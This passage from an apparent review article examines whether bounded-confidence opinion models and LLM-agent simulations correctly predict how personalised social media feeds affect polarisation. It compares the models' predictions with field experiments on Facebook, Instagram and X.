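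Lorenz's results for 1,001 agents contain rounding errors. His starting opinions were symmetrical around the middle, so the outcomes should have been too, but some were lopsided. He expected more careful arithmetic to change the results only slightly. Hegselmann, however, recommends using exact fractions, such as 1/5 instead of 0.2, which modern computers can handle.

Rounding matters much less when starting opinions are random than when they are evenly spaced, because even spacing often puts agents exactly ε apart. Hegselmann's simulations of radicals started with evenly spaced opinions, so some of the cases in which more radicals won fewer converts could be reversals like those in the table. The similar result for media outlets is more reliable because it averages over 100 runs.

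### Random changes of opinion

In the basic models, agents change their opinions only by influencing each other, and they always ignore opinions too far from their own. Real people also change their minds for private reasons and occasionally listen to someone they strongly disagree with. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, added both behaviours as random events to a model with 1,000 agents.

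In one model, every agent had a 0.1 per cent chance in each step of taking in any given opinion from beyond its confidence bound. This brought the whole population to consensus, however narrow the bound. For a rough idea of why, suppose there are two camps of 500 agents, at 0.25 and 0.75, and the bound, ε, is 0.15. In each step, an agent averages the 500 opinions in its own camp with, on average, half an opinion from the other, so it moves about 0.1 per cent of the way across. Both camps do this, so the gap shrinks by about 0.2 per cent per step. After roughly 600 steps it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15, and the camps merge.

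The second kind of randomness has the opposite effect. In each step, every agent has a 10 per cent chance of swapping its opinion for one drawn at random from the whole scale. Clusters lose members this way, but the agents who leave soon drift into a cluster again, so losses and gains balance. Clusters survived even when Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues kept the leak, and they formed even when everyone started at 0.5.

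| Random element | What happens to the clusters |
|---|---|
| None | They persist |
| Rare influence from beyond the bound | They merge |
| New opinions drawn from the whole scale, 10% chance per step | They persist |
| Both of these | They persist |
| New opinions drawn from the whole scale, 50% chance per step | They dissolve, because influence is too weak to rebuild them |
| Small nudges up or down | They drift until they meet and merge |

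The last row comes from earlier work that Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues describe. They think drawing a completely new opinion is a plausible way to represent newcomers replacing people who leave a group, but a less plausible way to represent outside influences on people who stay.

The choice of noise could therefore determine the apparent effect of a simulated recommender. If the only noise is rare leaks, matching similar people should only delay agreement, as it did when Sîrbu and colleagues removed the bound. With a steady flow of newcomers, a population with a narrow bound stays in clusters with or without a recommender. The recommender is most likely to look like the cause of a permanent split in a study without any noise.

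### How people respond, and to whom

Keijzer and Mäs argue that determining whether personalisation raises or lowers polarisation requires understanding communication at three levels. The individual level covers what people choose to express and how others' messages change their opinions. The local level covers who receives which message and when. The global level covers the shape of the whole network and how personalisation alters it.

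Two families of models make different assumptions about how individuals change their opinions. In reinforcement models, people become more extreme after talking to someone on their own side, because they hear new arguments for their view, and more moderate after hearing from the other side. In rejection models, people move toward opinions similar to their own and away from very distant ones.

A simplified version of each model shows how much their predictions differ. Four users hold opinions of −0.6, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. A personalised feed always shows them the other user on their own side. A mixed feed alternates between that user and their mirror image on the opposite side.

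- Under the reinforcement rule, users move 0.1 towards their own end of the scale after seeing their own side, and 0.1 back after seeing the other.
- Under the rejection rule, users move halfway towards anyone within 0.7 of them and 0.1 away from anyone further off.

The distance between the average opinions of the two sides starts at 1.0. After six rounds it is as follows.

| Rule | Personalised feed | Mixed feed |
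|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rejection | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Personalisation doubles the distance between opinions under the reinforcement rule, but under the rejection rule it prevents the growth in distance that a mixed feed causes. With more users spread along the scale, Keijzer and Mäs expect personalisation in a rejection model to lead to agreement, because moderates would gradually draw in the extremes. Under the basic bounded-confidence rule, a feed of similar opinions can keep people apart but cannot make them more extreme. Most experiments on people found little rejection, which counts against the rejection rule for ordinary disagreement, but they leave a good deal of room for reinforcement.

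The number of people a message reaches at once can change a model's result, even when everyone responds in the same way. On many platforms a post reaches all of a user's followers, whereas most opinion models have people talk in pairs. Keijzer and Mäs report that posting to many people at once produced more fragmentation and isolation than talking in pairs in Robert Axelrod's model, where people hold positions on several issues and interact only if they share at least one. Suppose B and C agree with A on two issues and with D on the third, and A and D agree on nothing. If A posts about the third issue and persuades both B and C, D has nothing in common with anyone. If A persuades only B in a private conversation, D still agrees with C and stays connected.

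At the global level, the open questions are how personalisation changes the network and how that changes what spreads through it. In Veider and colleagues' simulations, for example, suggesting only friends of friends broke the network into many small groups. Keijzer and Mäs also warn against reading too much into small effects. A study of Facebook found that its algorithms made feeds more one-sided, but considerably less than users' own choices did. In some models, however, polarisation hardly responds to growing similarity until a tipping point, so a small push could matter a great deal in a population already close to one.

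In *Job Done?*, Liu, Mäs and colleagues (2023) combine bounded confidence with negative relationships and discuss what this implies for personalised networks. People who think alike can still have a negative relationship, which a rule based only on the distance between opinions cannot represent. Suppose two rivals with opinions of 0.45 and 0.55 move apart whenever they meet. Sîrbu and colleagues' recommender would pair them often because their opinions are close, and would push them apart. If they were not rivals, the same meetings would bring them together.

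### The numbers on the scale

Modellers usually turn survey answers into evenly spaced numbers, although "agree" may not be as far from "neutral" as it is from "strongly agree". Suppose three people score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and ε is 0.25. The first is 0.3 away from the second and hears nobody, while the other two meet at 0.6. Squaring every score keeps both ends of the scale and the order of the people, but changes the scores to 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49. The gaps between neighbours are now 0.21 and 0.24, so everyone can hear their neighbours. Under the simultaneous rule, all three agree after two rounds.

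Squaring the scale also changes whom the recommender is more likely to choose. On the original scale with γ = 1, the matching formula gives the middle person a 60 per cent chance of meeting the person at 0.7. On the squared scale, it gives them a 53 per cent chance of meeting the other neighbour. Neither scale is more correct unless somebody has measured how large the differences between answers feel to respondents.

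Shifting the opinion scale or stretching it uniformly does not change the outcome, as long as the confidence bound ε is stretched by the same factor. Molignini proves this for the rule in which everyone updates at once, but leaves open which uneven relabellings of the scale preserve the outcome.

Measurement errors can leave the outcome uncertain even on an agreed scale. Kurz considers four agents whose opinions are about 1 apart, each known to within 0.1, with ε somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The agents could end up in anywhere from one to four groups. The range of possible outcomes narrows with more agents or better measurements, but a survey answer on a five-point scale is hardly more precise than the measurements Kurz assumed.

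### How long is a step?

A simulation's final state matters in practice only if a real population could reach it, and a simulated step has no agreed length in days. Sîrbu and colleagues ended a run after opinions had hardly changed for at least 1,000 rounds. With two meetings per agent per round, this period alone takes 2,000 meetings per agent. If a meeting is a post that somebody reads, a user of X who reads 300 posts a day would reach that number in about a week. If a meeting is a reply, the Reddit users whom Monti and colleagues studied, who wrote about 24 a year, would need about 83 years.

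A run can also look finished long before opinions stop changing. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues tried a version in which the chance of influence falls smoothly with distance and never reaches zero. When the fall was so steep that the chance at a distance of 0.5 was about one in a million, the population was still divided after 5,000 steps. They let 20 runs continue, and all reached consensus, after about 30,000 steps on average. If a step is an hour, the population is still divided after about seven months and takes almost three and a half years on average to reach consensus. If a step is a day, those times are more than 13 years and about 82 years.

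Lorenz found something similar near the settings where consensus returns in his model. After eight rounds the population seemed to have settled into three large blocks with two small groups between them. But the small groups were still influenced by the blocks on both sides, and very slowly pulled them together. He saw no upper limit to how long this takes as the number of agents grows. Kurz computes that seven agents always settle within 12 rounds under the simultaneous rule, but the worst-case time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of agents.

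A modeller can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting opinions after a stated number of posts per user instead of at the end of the run. When biased matching only slows agreement, the recommender will look divisive after 500 posts and harmless after 50,000, and a regulator would presumably care more about the earlier result.

### Checks before crediting the recommender

A result that fails one of the checks below can still be worth publishing if the claim includes the assumption it depends on, such as "in a population without newcomers".

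1. **Run pairs.** Start the simulation with and without the recommender from the same opinions, for many random starts. Report how many runs ended in each way, because an average of 1.5 clusters may mean that half the runs split.
2. **Move ε a little.** If changing ε by 0.01 alters the outcome as much as switching on the recommender does, the population is sitting on a threshold. The study should then show how wide the affected range of ε is.
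3. **Change the size and the arithmetic.** Repeat the runs with ten times as many agents. If the starting opinions are evenly spaced, use exact fractions.
4. **Add noise to both versions.** Include rare influence from beyond the bound, then newcomers with fresh opinions, then both.
5. **Swap the influence rule.** Cinus and colleagues did this with two rules. A stronger test would include one reinforcement rule and one rejection rule, since these are the likeliest to reverse the sign of the effect.
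6. **Relabel the scale.** Square the opinions, take their square roots, and rerun the model each time with ε and γ unchanged.
7. **Count exposures.** State how many posts or conversations per user the effect takes to appear, and check that a real user could have that many in the period the claim covers.

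## Do the models predict real opinion change and real feed effects?

A model can pass all seven checks and still be wrong about people, because the checks only compare simulations with other simulations. To test the models against real data, researchers can use a fitted model to forecast the next survey, or run randomized experiments on real feeds to see whether opinions change as the models predict.

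### Forecasting the next survey

Moor-Smith and Carpentras ran the forecasting test on four models. The first two are the Deffuant–Weisbuch and Hegselmann–Krause models. Carpentras and colleagues derived the third from their experiment on how people change their answers. In the fourth, which Peter Duggins published in 2017, each agent has its own levels of intolerance, susceptibility and conformity.

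Each model gets a score:

score = 1 − (total error of the model) / (total error of the no-change model)

The error is the Wasserstein distance between each forecast and the next real distribution, summed over all the forecasts. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does as well as assuming no change scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. If the no-change errors add up to 0.40 and the fitted model's errors to 0.30, the score is 0.25.

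On artificial data, the calibration worked when opinions had changed enough. Otherwise, it tended to choose parameters that kept opinions fixed. Where it worked, small random errors in the data did not make the results worse for three of the four models.

The real data came from the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in over 30 countries every two years since 2002. Most answers hardly changed between rounds, so the researchers kept only series whose changes added up to at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose six:

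- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

All four models scored about 0 on all six. The calibration had mostly frozen opinions again, so the models were repeating the last survey.

This is partly because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their averages. Suppose a scandal lowers everybody's trust by 0.03. The no-change forecast is then off by exactly 0.03. The Deffuant–Weisbuch model cannot move the average, so any forecast it makes from the last round is off by at least 0.03. Its best possible score is therefore 0, which calibration can reach by switching influence off.

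Real changes are also small, even in series chosen for changing a lot. A total change of 0.3 over ten intervals is 0.03 per interval, as if three people in ten had moved one point on an 11-point answer scale. Each round also questions different people. With 1,500 respondents per round, two rounds will differ by about 0.01 even if the population's opinions have not changed, and no model can forecast this sampling difference.

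Eleven rounds also leave few forecasts to score once some rounds are used for calibration. And the procedure penalises models with a lot of randomness. Even with the true parameter values, Duggins's model did worse than the no-change forecast in 72 per cent of runs on data it had generated itself, so its score of 0 on real surveys is weak evidence against it. This defence doesn't apply to the two classic models, because their results vary little from run to run and they need only small changes to beat the baseline.

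None of the four models includes a recommender, and the survey didn't record what respondents read online. The result is therefore evidence against the rules for opinion change, including the two that recommender studies use most often, but it doesn't test the matching formula. Adding γ would not have helped, because if the calibration sets ε close to zero, nobody influences anybody and every value of γ gives the same forecast.

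Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions do not seem to follow any of the four models, though they tested only six series. This matters less to people who defend simple models as explanations, because they never claimed the models could forecast. It is a bigger problem for proposals to test new feeds on a calibrated population, because if calibration produces simulated people whose opinions don't change, every feed will pass the test.

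### Fewer like-minded posts

Experiments on real feeds avoid the problem of fitting. The largest early ones took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a newest-first feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over periods of up to three months.

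Ludwig and colleagues point out that this compares two whole feeds, so it does not isolate the effect of filtering by opinion. They suggest that extra hate speech and untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed may have cancelled out any benefit. But on Facebook the newest-first feed contained less uncivil content, so there the untrustworthy content alone would have had to cancel out the benefit.

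Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed something much closer to the matching bias. For three months, Facebook moved down everything in the treated group's feeds from friends, Pages and groups that shared a participant's political leaning. About half of the 23,377 participants were in the control group. Like-minded sources supplied 54 per cent of what the control group saw and 36 per cent of what the treated group saw. Sources from the other side supplied 21 and 28 per cent, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Eight measures of attitudes, including issue positions, ideological extremity and affective polarisation, showed no detectable change, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

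That result puts a limit on how strongly a post can influence its reader. Counting only sources with a political leaning, the other side's share rose from 28 to 44 per cent. If opinions influence people at any distance, and each post closes a small share of the gap between its opinion and the reader's, a treated user's opinion would eventually settle closer to the other side by 16 per cent of the distance between the camps. That shift is 0.31 standard deviations if half the distance between the camps is one standard deviation. The result rules out effects above 0.12, so treated users made at most about two fifths of the shift in three months. They saw about 160 posts a day from sources with a political leaning, so each post closed no more than about 0.00003 of the gap between its opinion and the reader's. If only political posts count, which make up about 7 per cent of what a typical user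 sees, the limit is about 0.0005.

Sîrbu and colleagues set μ to 0.5, so two agents who influence each other move to the midpoint of their opinions. Given the null result that Nyhan and colleagues found on Facebook, one meeting in the simulation cannot stand for one post unless most of the other side's posts lie beyond the confidence bound. If they do, extra posts from the other side have no effect, and the model predicts the null result. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish people who ignore the other side from people who barely respond to any post.

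Nyhan and colleagues also warn that removing like-minded content may not reverse the effects of adding it. For ethical reasons, they only removed it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested adding it, with 8,883 Americans on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of the four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of real YouTube recommendations. A slanted list had three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the other side, while a balanced list had two of each.

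The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their policy opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only clear effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among one group of moderates, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and whether the videos became more extreme had no effect on their opinions.

The first three experiments changed what people watched less than it may seem. Someone choosing at random from slanted lists would watch about 2.5 videos out of four on the side of the first one, against 2 from balanced lists. If the videos lie 0.3 to either side of a moderate viewer, who moves a share μ of the way towards each one, the slanted lists would leave the viewer about 0.02 further towards the first video's side when μ is 0.1, and at most about 0.04 further for any μ. Liu and colleagues could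 reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Their result is good evidence against the idea that half an hour of slanted recommendations radicalises people, but it is only a weak test of an averaging rule.

Ludwig and colleagues found the rise in issue polarisation among moderates by comparing same-side articles with randomly chosen ones, which is a stronger contrast. After five articles, the rise was about a fifth of a standard deviation for a reader exactly in the political centre. They measured it straight after people read the articles, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

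### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Facebook studies only tested removing personalisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested adding it. In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Three quarters of them had been using the ranked feed before.

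People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. People who switched the other way did not change. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggested in a statement that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

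Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off to changes in whom people follow. Compared with the newest-first feed, the ranked feed contained 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People who were new to it started following conservative activists, and turning off the ranking did not undo those follows. By the end, their newest-first feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. These experimental results support the concern that a newest-first baseline still reflects earlier ranking.

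Simulations in which the recommender changes the follow network, such as the one by Cinus and colleagues, include this mechanism. The basic bounded-confidence model produces a similar asymmetry for another reason. Once a recommender has helped push two camps further apart than ε, removing it cannot bring them back together. The model therefore predicts a null result from switching off a ranking in a population that has already split, but a null result is also what we would expect if feeds had no effect.

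The direction of the effect is harder for these models to explain, because the matching formula has no way to favour the right. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, which does fit a confidence bound. But only 1,206 people started on the newest-first feed, too few to test this reliably. They had also chosen that feed themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

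### Hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the tone of the feed but not the choice of accounts. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted the users' feeds, and a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

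After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the extension altered them for seven. It moved hostile posts far down for one group, and for another it inserted hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Piccardi and colleagues then asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as small as 0.15. The researchers found no significant change in how often people reposted or liked posts.

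The inserted posts came from the participants' own side. A model in which only the distance between opinions matters would predict that these posts have no effect, because meeting someone who agrees with you doesn't change your opinion.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer version with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, another did the same and moved toxic posts down, and a third added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that both parties' supporters would probably value and the other with posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Across all five, affective polarisation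 fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

Six months of treatment produced no larger change than one week had in the earlier study. If each hostile post added a little lasting dislike, the longer study should have found a much larger change. The comparison is rough, because the treatments differed and the extension could not change feeds on people's phones, but it doesn't support the idea that small effects accumulate.

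The two studies also suggest why the Facebook experiments left affective polarisation unchanged. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts by a third, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent. On this evidence, hostile posts are a more likely cause of people's dislike of their opponents than like-minded posts are.

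### One user's feed or everybody's

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered volunteers while almost everyone else's stayed the same. The simulations usually change every feed at once and run until opinions settle. The results can differ even if the model is exactly right.

In Sîrbu and colleagues' model, 500 agents usually split into two camps when ε is 0.32 and the matching bias is 1.6. If one agent gets random matching from the start, the other 499 still form two camps, and that agent joins one of them because there is no other camp to join. Comparing that agent with the others would show no effect, even though all 500 would agree if they all got random matching.

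The difference is smaller when influence has no cut-off. In this example, two camps start at 0.25 and 0.75, and each round every user moves a tenth of the way towards the average opinion in their feed. At first, 10 per cent of each feed comes from the other camp, and a new ranking raises this to 30 per cent. The table shows how far the new ranking moves a user towards the other side, and the last column gives the position after 50 rounds.

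| Whose feed changes | Bounded confidence, ε = 0.32 | Influence at any distance |
|---|---|---|
| One user's, after the camps have formed | 0 | 0.045 |
| Everybody's, after the camps have formed | 0 | 0.080 |
| Everybody's, before the camps form | 0.25 | Agreement comes sooner |

When users can influence each other however far apart their opinions are, the experiment on one user measures a little over half of the full effect. The treated user sees more of the other side, but the rest of their own camp does not move with them and keeps pulling them back.

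Experiments on scattered users also miss any change in what people post, as Milli and colleagues point out about Guess and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues list the fixed supply of videos as a limitation of their study. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall further if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, partly because creators would have an incentive to make the kind of post the rankings favour. That is plausible but untested, and the effect could also be the opposite if creators learned to write hostile posts in compassionate language.

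### Which predictions survive

| What the models imply | What the experiments found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by similarity favours neither end of the scale | X's ranked feed moved people who were new to it to the right | Wrong as a description of X |
| Only the distance between opinions matters | Hostile posts from people's own side made them colder towards the other | Wrong for affective polarisation |
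| One encounter closes a large share of the gap | A large change in political exposure on Facebook had no measurable effect | Wrong if an encounter is a post, unless the other side is beyond the bound |
| Removing a recommender does not reunite a divided population | Switching off the ranking had no effect on X, Facebook or Instagram | Consistent, but follow lists or weak influence would explain it too |
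| Personalisation divides a population that would otherwise agree | No experiment changed a whole population's feeds | Untested |
| Personalisation delays agreement | No experiment lasted longer than about six months | Untested |

The two untested predictions are the main findings of the 2019 paper, and no experiment so far could have refuted them. An experiment of the same kind with more people would estimate the individual effect more precisely but would not test those predictions.

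### An experiment that could test them

A proper test would assign feeds to communities.

1. **Divide the network.** Split a platform's users into groups that follow each other a lot and have few links to other groups. Draw lots for each group, not for each user.
2. **Vary the share of users treated.** Change nobody's feed in some communities, a fifth of the feeds in others and every feed in the rest. If the effect on a treated user grows with the share, experiments on scattered volunteers understate what a platform-wide change would do.
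3. **Include newcomers.** Gauthier and colleagues' result means that established users carry the old ranking with them in their follow lists. Nyhan and colleagues also call for experiments among new users.
4. **Keep going for a year or more.** Survey the same people several times, and log every post that each of them sees, since engagement data alone cannot separate the user's tolerance from the feed's filtering.
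5. **Publish the forecasts first.** Modellers should state what their fitted models predict for each group before the results come in, with the no-change forecast alongside.

The competing models predict different results for step 2. If people influence each other however far apart their opinions are, the effect should rise steadily with the share of treated users. If influence stops beyond a fixed difference in opinion, the treatment should have no effect in communities that have already split, while mixed communities of newcomers might divide or agree depending on the feed.

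Assigning whole communities instead of individual users makes the estimates less precise. People in the same community influence each other and react to the same events, so each extra person adds less information. With 100 users in each community and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the study needs about six times as many people (1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95) for the same precision. Matching 20,000 individually assigned users would take about 119,000.

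Outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment on Facebook or X without the company's help, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such collaborations with academics as rare and highly selective. Browser extensions need no permission from the platform, but they reach only volunteers, who seldom follow one another, and in these studies they worked only on computers. Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest using platforms such as Bluesky, which let outsiders supply the recommender. A research team could offer its own feed there, record what it showed and compare versions without asking the company. The team would still have to persuade whole groups of friends to use the feed, and people who choose Bluesky may not respond as Facebook's users would.

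Platforms could learn a lot from changes they already plan to make. When Facebook began in January 2018 to favour posts that attract comments, it could have introduced the new ranking in randomly chosen regions some months before the others and surveyed people in both groups.

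## Do language-model agents remove the limits?

Platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on whole communities, so studying how a feed would affect everyone still requires simulated users. Some researchers now build them from large language models, the software behind chatbots. Instead of using a formula to update opinions, they have the language model read a post, play the part of a user and output that user's new opinion. Tone, wording and topic can then matter, because the language model processes the whole post and not just a number. If this works, it removes one of the main objections to the numerical models.

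### Labels in place of numbers

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, by Ali Safarpoor Dehkordi and three colleagues, compares two kinds of recommender in a network of 100 language-model agents that mostly discuss remote work. Each agent's opinion is one of eleven labels, from "as strongly against as you can be" through "neutral or undecided" to the opposite extreme, stored as numbers from −1 to 1. Each agent also has one of five levels of stubbornness.

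1. The program picks an agent, favouring the more active ones, and the language model writes a post of one to three sentences that fits the agent's label.
2. The post goes to the agent's neighbours in the network and to anyone the recommender adds.
3. For each reader, the language model receives the post, the reader's current label and stubbornness, and whether reader and author are connected. It then chooses a label for the reader's new opinion.

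Agents have no memory, so a tenth insulting post affects a reader no differently from the first.

To show what numerical rules leave out, the researchers tested agents who opposed remote work, with opinions from −0.2 to −0.6. Each agent received a post from a friend whose opinion was 0.6, and in half the trials the post included the sentence "Honestly, anyone who thinks otherwise just isn't paying attention." Without that sentence, agents moved 0.23 towards the friend on average, and 53 per cent moved closer. With it, the average shift fell to 0.06 and the share to 27 per cent. The Deffuant–Weisbuch model would predict the same movement in both cases.

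A second comparison is less convincing. The researchers placed one group of 20 agents at −1 and another 20 at 1, with few links between the groups, and found that the path of polarisation depended on how densely each group was linked internally. Bounded-confidence agents would not move here, but only because they all start at one of two extremes. Repeated averaging does respond to density, because extra links inside a group reduce the influence of the few links between groups and slow agreement.

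### How much the recommender added

One recommender adds 200 links to the network before the run begins, much as "People You May Know" does. The other leaves the network unchanged and shows each post to four extra users. Either way, a post reaches about nine readers on average instead of five. The researchers tested each recommender with two ways of choosing the new links or extra readers, one based on shared neighbours and one that also favours similar opinions.

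They measured polarisation by the variance of opinions, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the agents are at each extreme. Without a recommender, the variance averaged 0.64 after 200 steps. With one, it was higher in all four settings, by 0.05 to 0.12. The largest rise is about a fifth of the level without a recommender, and increases the standard deviation from 0.80 to about 0.87. With only ten runs per setting, the true size of that rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21.

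| Variation | Rise in variance over no recommender |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Same total number of posts read | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| A network of five distinct communities | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Other topics (online study, public transport, online shopping) and language models | Present in most settings, but its size varies |
| Very large numbers of recommendations | Sometimes smaller than with moderate numbers |

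None of the topics divides people along party lines as immigration does, so the table says little about politics.

The recommender's effect is also small compared with the change that occurred without one. The researchers' method for generating starting opinions gives a variance of roughly 0.15, so conversation between neighbours alone raised it by about 0.5. Under pairwise compromise, the variance could not have risen.

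### An influence rule written in English

The prompt, meaning the language model's written instructions, helps to explain that rise. It states that an agreeing post can strengthen the reader's view, that a convincing post may persuade, especially if its view is close to the reader's, and that a strongly opposing or dismissive post can push the reader further away. These instructions put reinforcement, a soft confidence bound and repulsion into words. The experiment on tone therefore partly tests whether the language model follows instructions, because the prompt already states that dismissive posts can push readers away.

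Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured how agents given their prompt responded to posts. Agents were most likely to change their opinion when the post was 0.4 to 0.6 away from it, which is 20 to 30 per cent of the scale. When reader and author were at opposite extremes, the chance fell to between 8 and 24 per cent, depending on the language model. After a post from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases. The Groningen students moved away far less often, and their answers showed no such drop at large distances.

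The language models also had unintended leanings. Averaged over all combinations of reader and author, GPT-4.1-mini moved opinions 0.022 in favour of remote work per post, and a DeepSeek model moved them 0.029 against it. An agent reads about 18 posts in a run with a recommender, so if the drift stayed constant, it would add up to about 0.4 in favour with GPT-4.1-mini or 0.5 against with the DeepSeek model, on a scale of length 2.

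Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, found similar weaknesses in their review of 35 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people, or another language model, whether the agents seemed believable. Most studies ran the simulation only once, and calibration usually meant rewording the prompt until the output looked right. They also warn that language models have been trained on the social science that the simulations are supposed to reproduce. If agents form echo chambers, the cause may be the simulated platform or the many papers on echo chambers in the training data.

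They argue that researchers should validate the mechanism under study. For a simulated feed, that could mean checking how agents' responses change with what they see, which realistic prose does not show.

Cost makes the problem worse by discouraging repeated runs. Larooij and Törnberg priced a small simulation of 100 agents at $5 a run, using the cheapest OpenAI model available in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with 100 runs per combination as Sîrbu and colleagues did, would cost $50,000. Prices change, but a numerical model with 100 agents runs on a laptop for almost nothing.

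*Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), by the same two researchers, had also tested platform designs with language-model agents. They gave 500 agents profiles from an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow each other. Half of each agent's timeline came from accounts it followed and half from strangers' widely reposted posts. About 92 per cent of the resulting links were within one political group. The researchers then tested six changes to the platform. Showing more posts from the other party made little difference. Showing strangers' posts newest first spread attention more evenly, but it strengthened the association between extreme views and influence. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning raised the share of links between groups from about 8 to 13 per cent, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

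Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these problems come less from ranking than from the way reposts lead people to new accounts to follow. The field experiment on X gives this some support, because users kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. But the simulation tracked followers and attention, so it can't show whether any of the six changes would alter opinions.

### Real people among simulated ones

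In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) put 122 people on a simulated platform. Each person spent ten minutes as the only human among 30 agents who had been debating universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Some people saw a heated debate and others a moderate one. The feed was either balanced or tilted 70 to 30 towards one side.

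On a five-point scale, participants rated the heated debate as more polarised (4.46 against 3.35) and more emotional (3.58 against 2.44). They also wrote fewer comments in it. Changes in their own opinions did not differ significantly between debates or between feeds. But with about 40 people per type of feed, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about a quarter of a point. It could therefore have missed even the largest shift that Liu, Hu and colleagues found in their video experiments, which would be about 0.2 points on this scale.

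The ratings show that language models can write a debate that people experience as heated. This is a fairly modest result, because the prompts asked for heated debate. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), a longer account of the project, reports that agents with strong opinions were instructed to use emotional language and present opposing views as threats. The ability is still useful to experimenters, who need posts in many tones and at many distances from people's own opinions to measure how they respond.

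The study doesn't validate how the agents respond to posts. A formula determined which posts they reacted to, and their opinions stayed fixed while they produced the debate. Donkers and Ziegler didn't ask the agents to predict what a participant would think after ten minutes on the platform, which would have been a direct test.

### Agents built from real conversations

The obvious reply to these objections is to calibrate the agents with real data. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) started from Twitter conversations around Italy's 2022 general election and gave each of 100 agents a party coalition, an activity level and a typical level of toxicity drawn from the data. The agents discussed immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a state benefit for people in poverty over 21 simulated days.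 At the end of each day, the language model updated the opinions of the active agents.

The researchers compared how often each coalition's supporters replied to their own side in the simulation and in reality. With the smaller of two language models and a feed of popular recent posts from followed accounts, the median correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.6 for a feed of random posts. However, each correlation is calculated from only four data points, one per coalition, so it must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91 per cent of the correlations were not significant. Replies between coalitions matched reality less well, with median correlations between 0.17 and 0.4.

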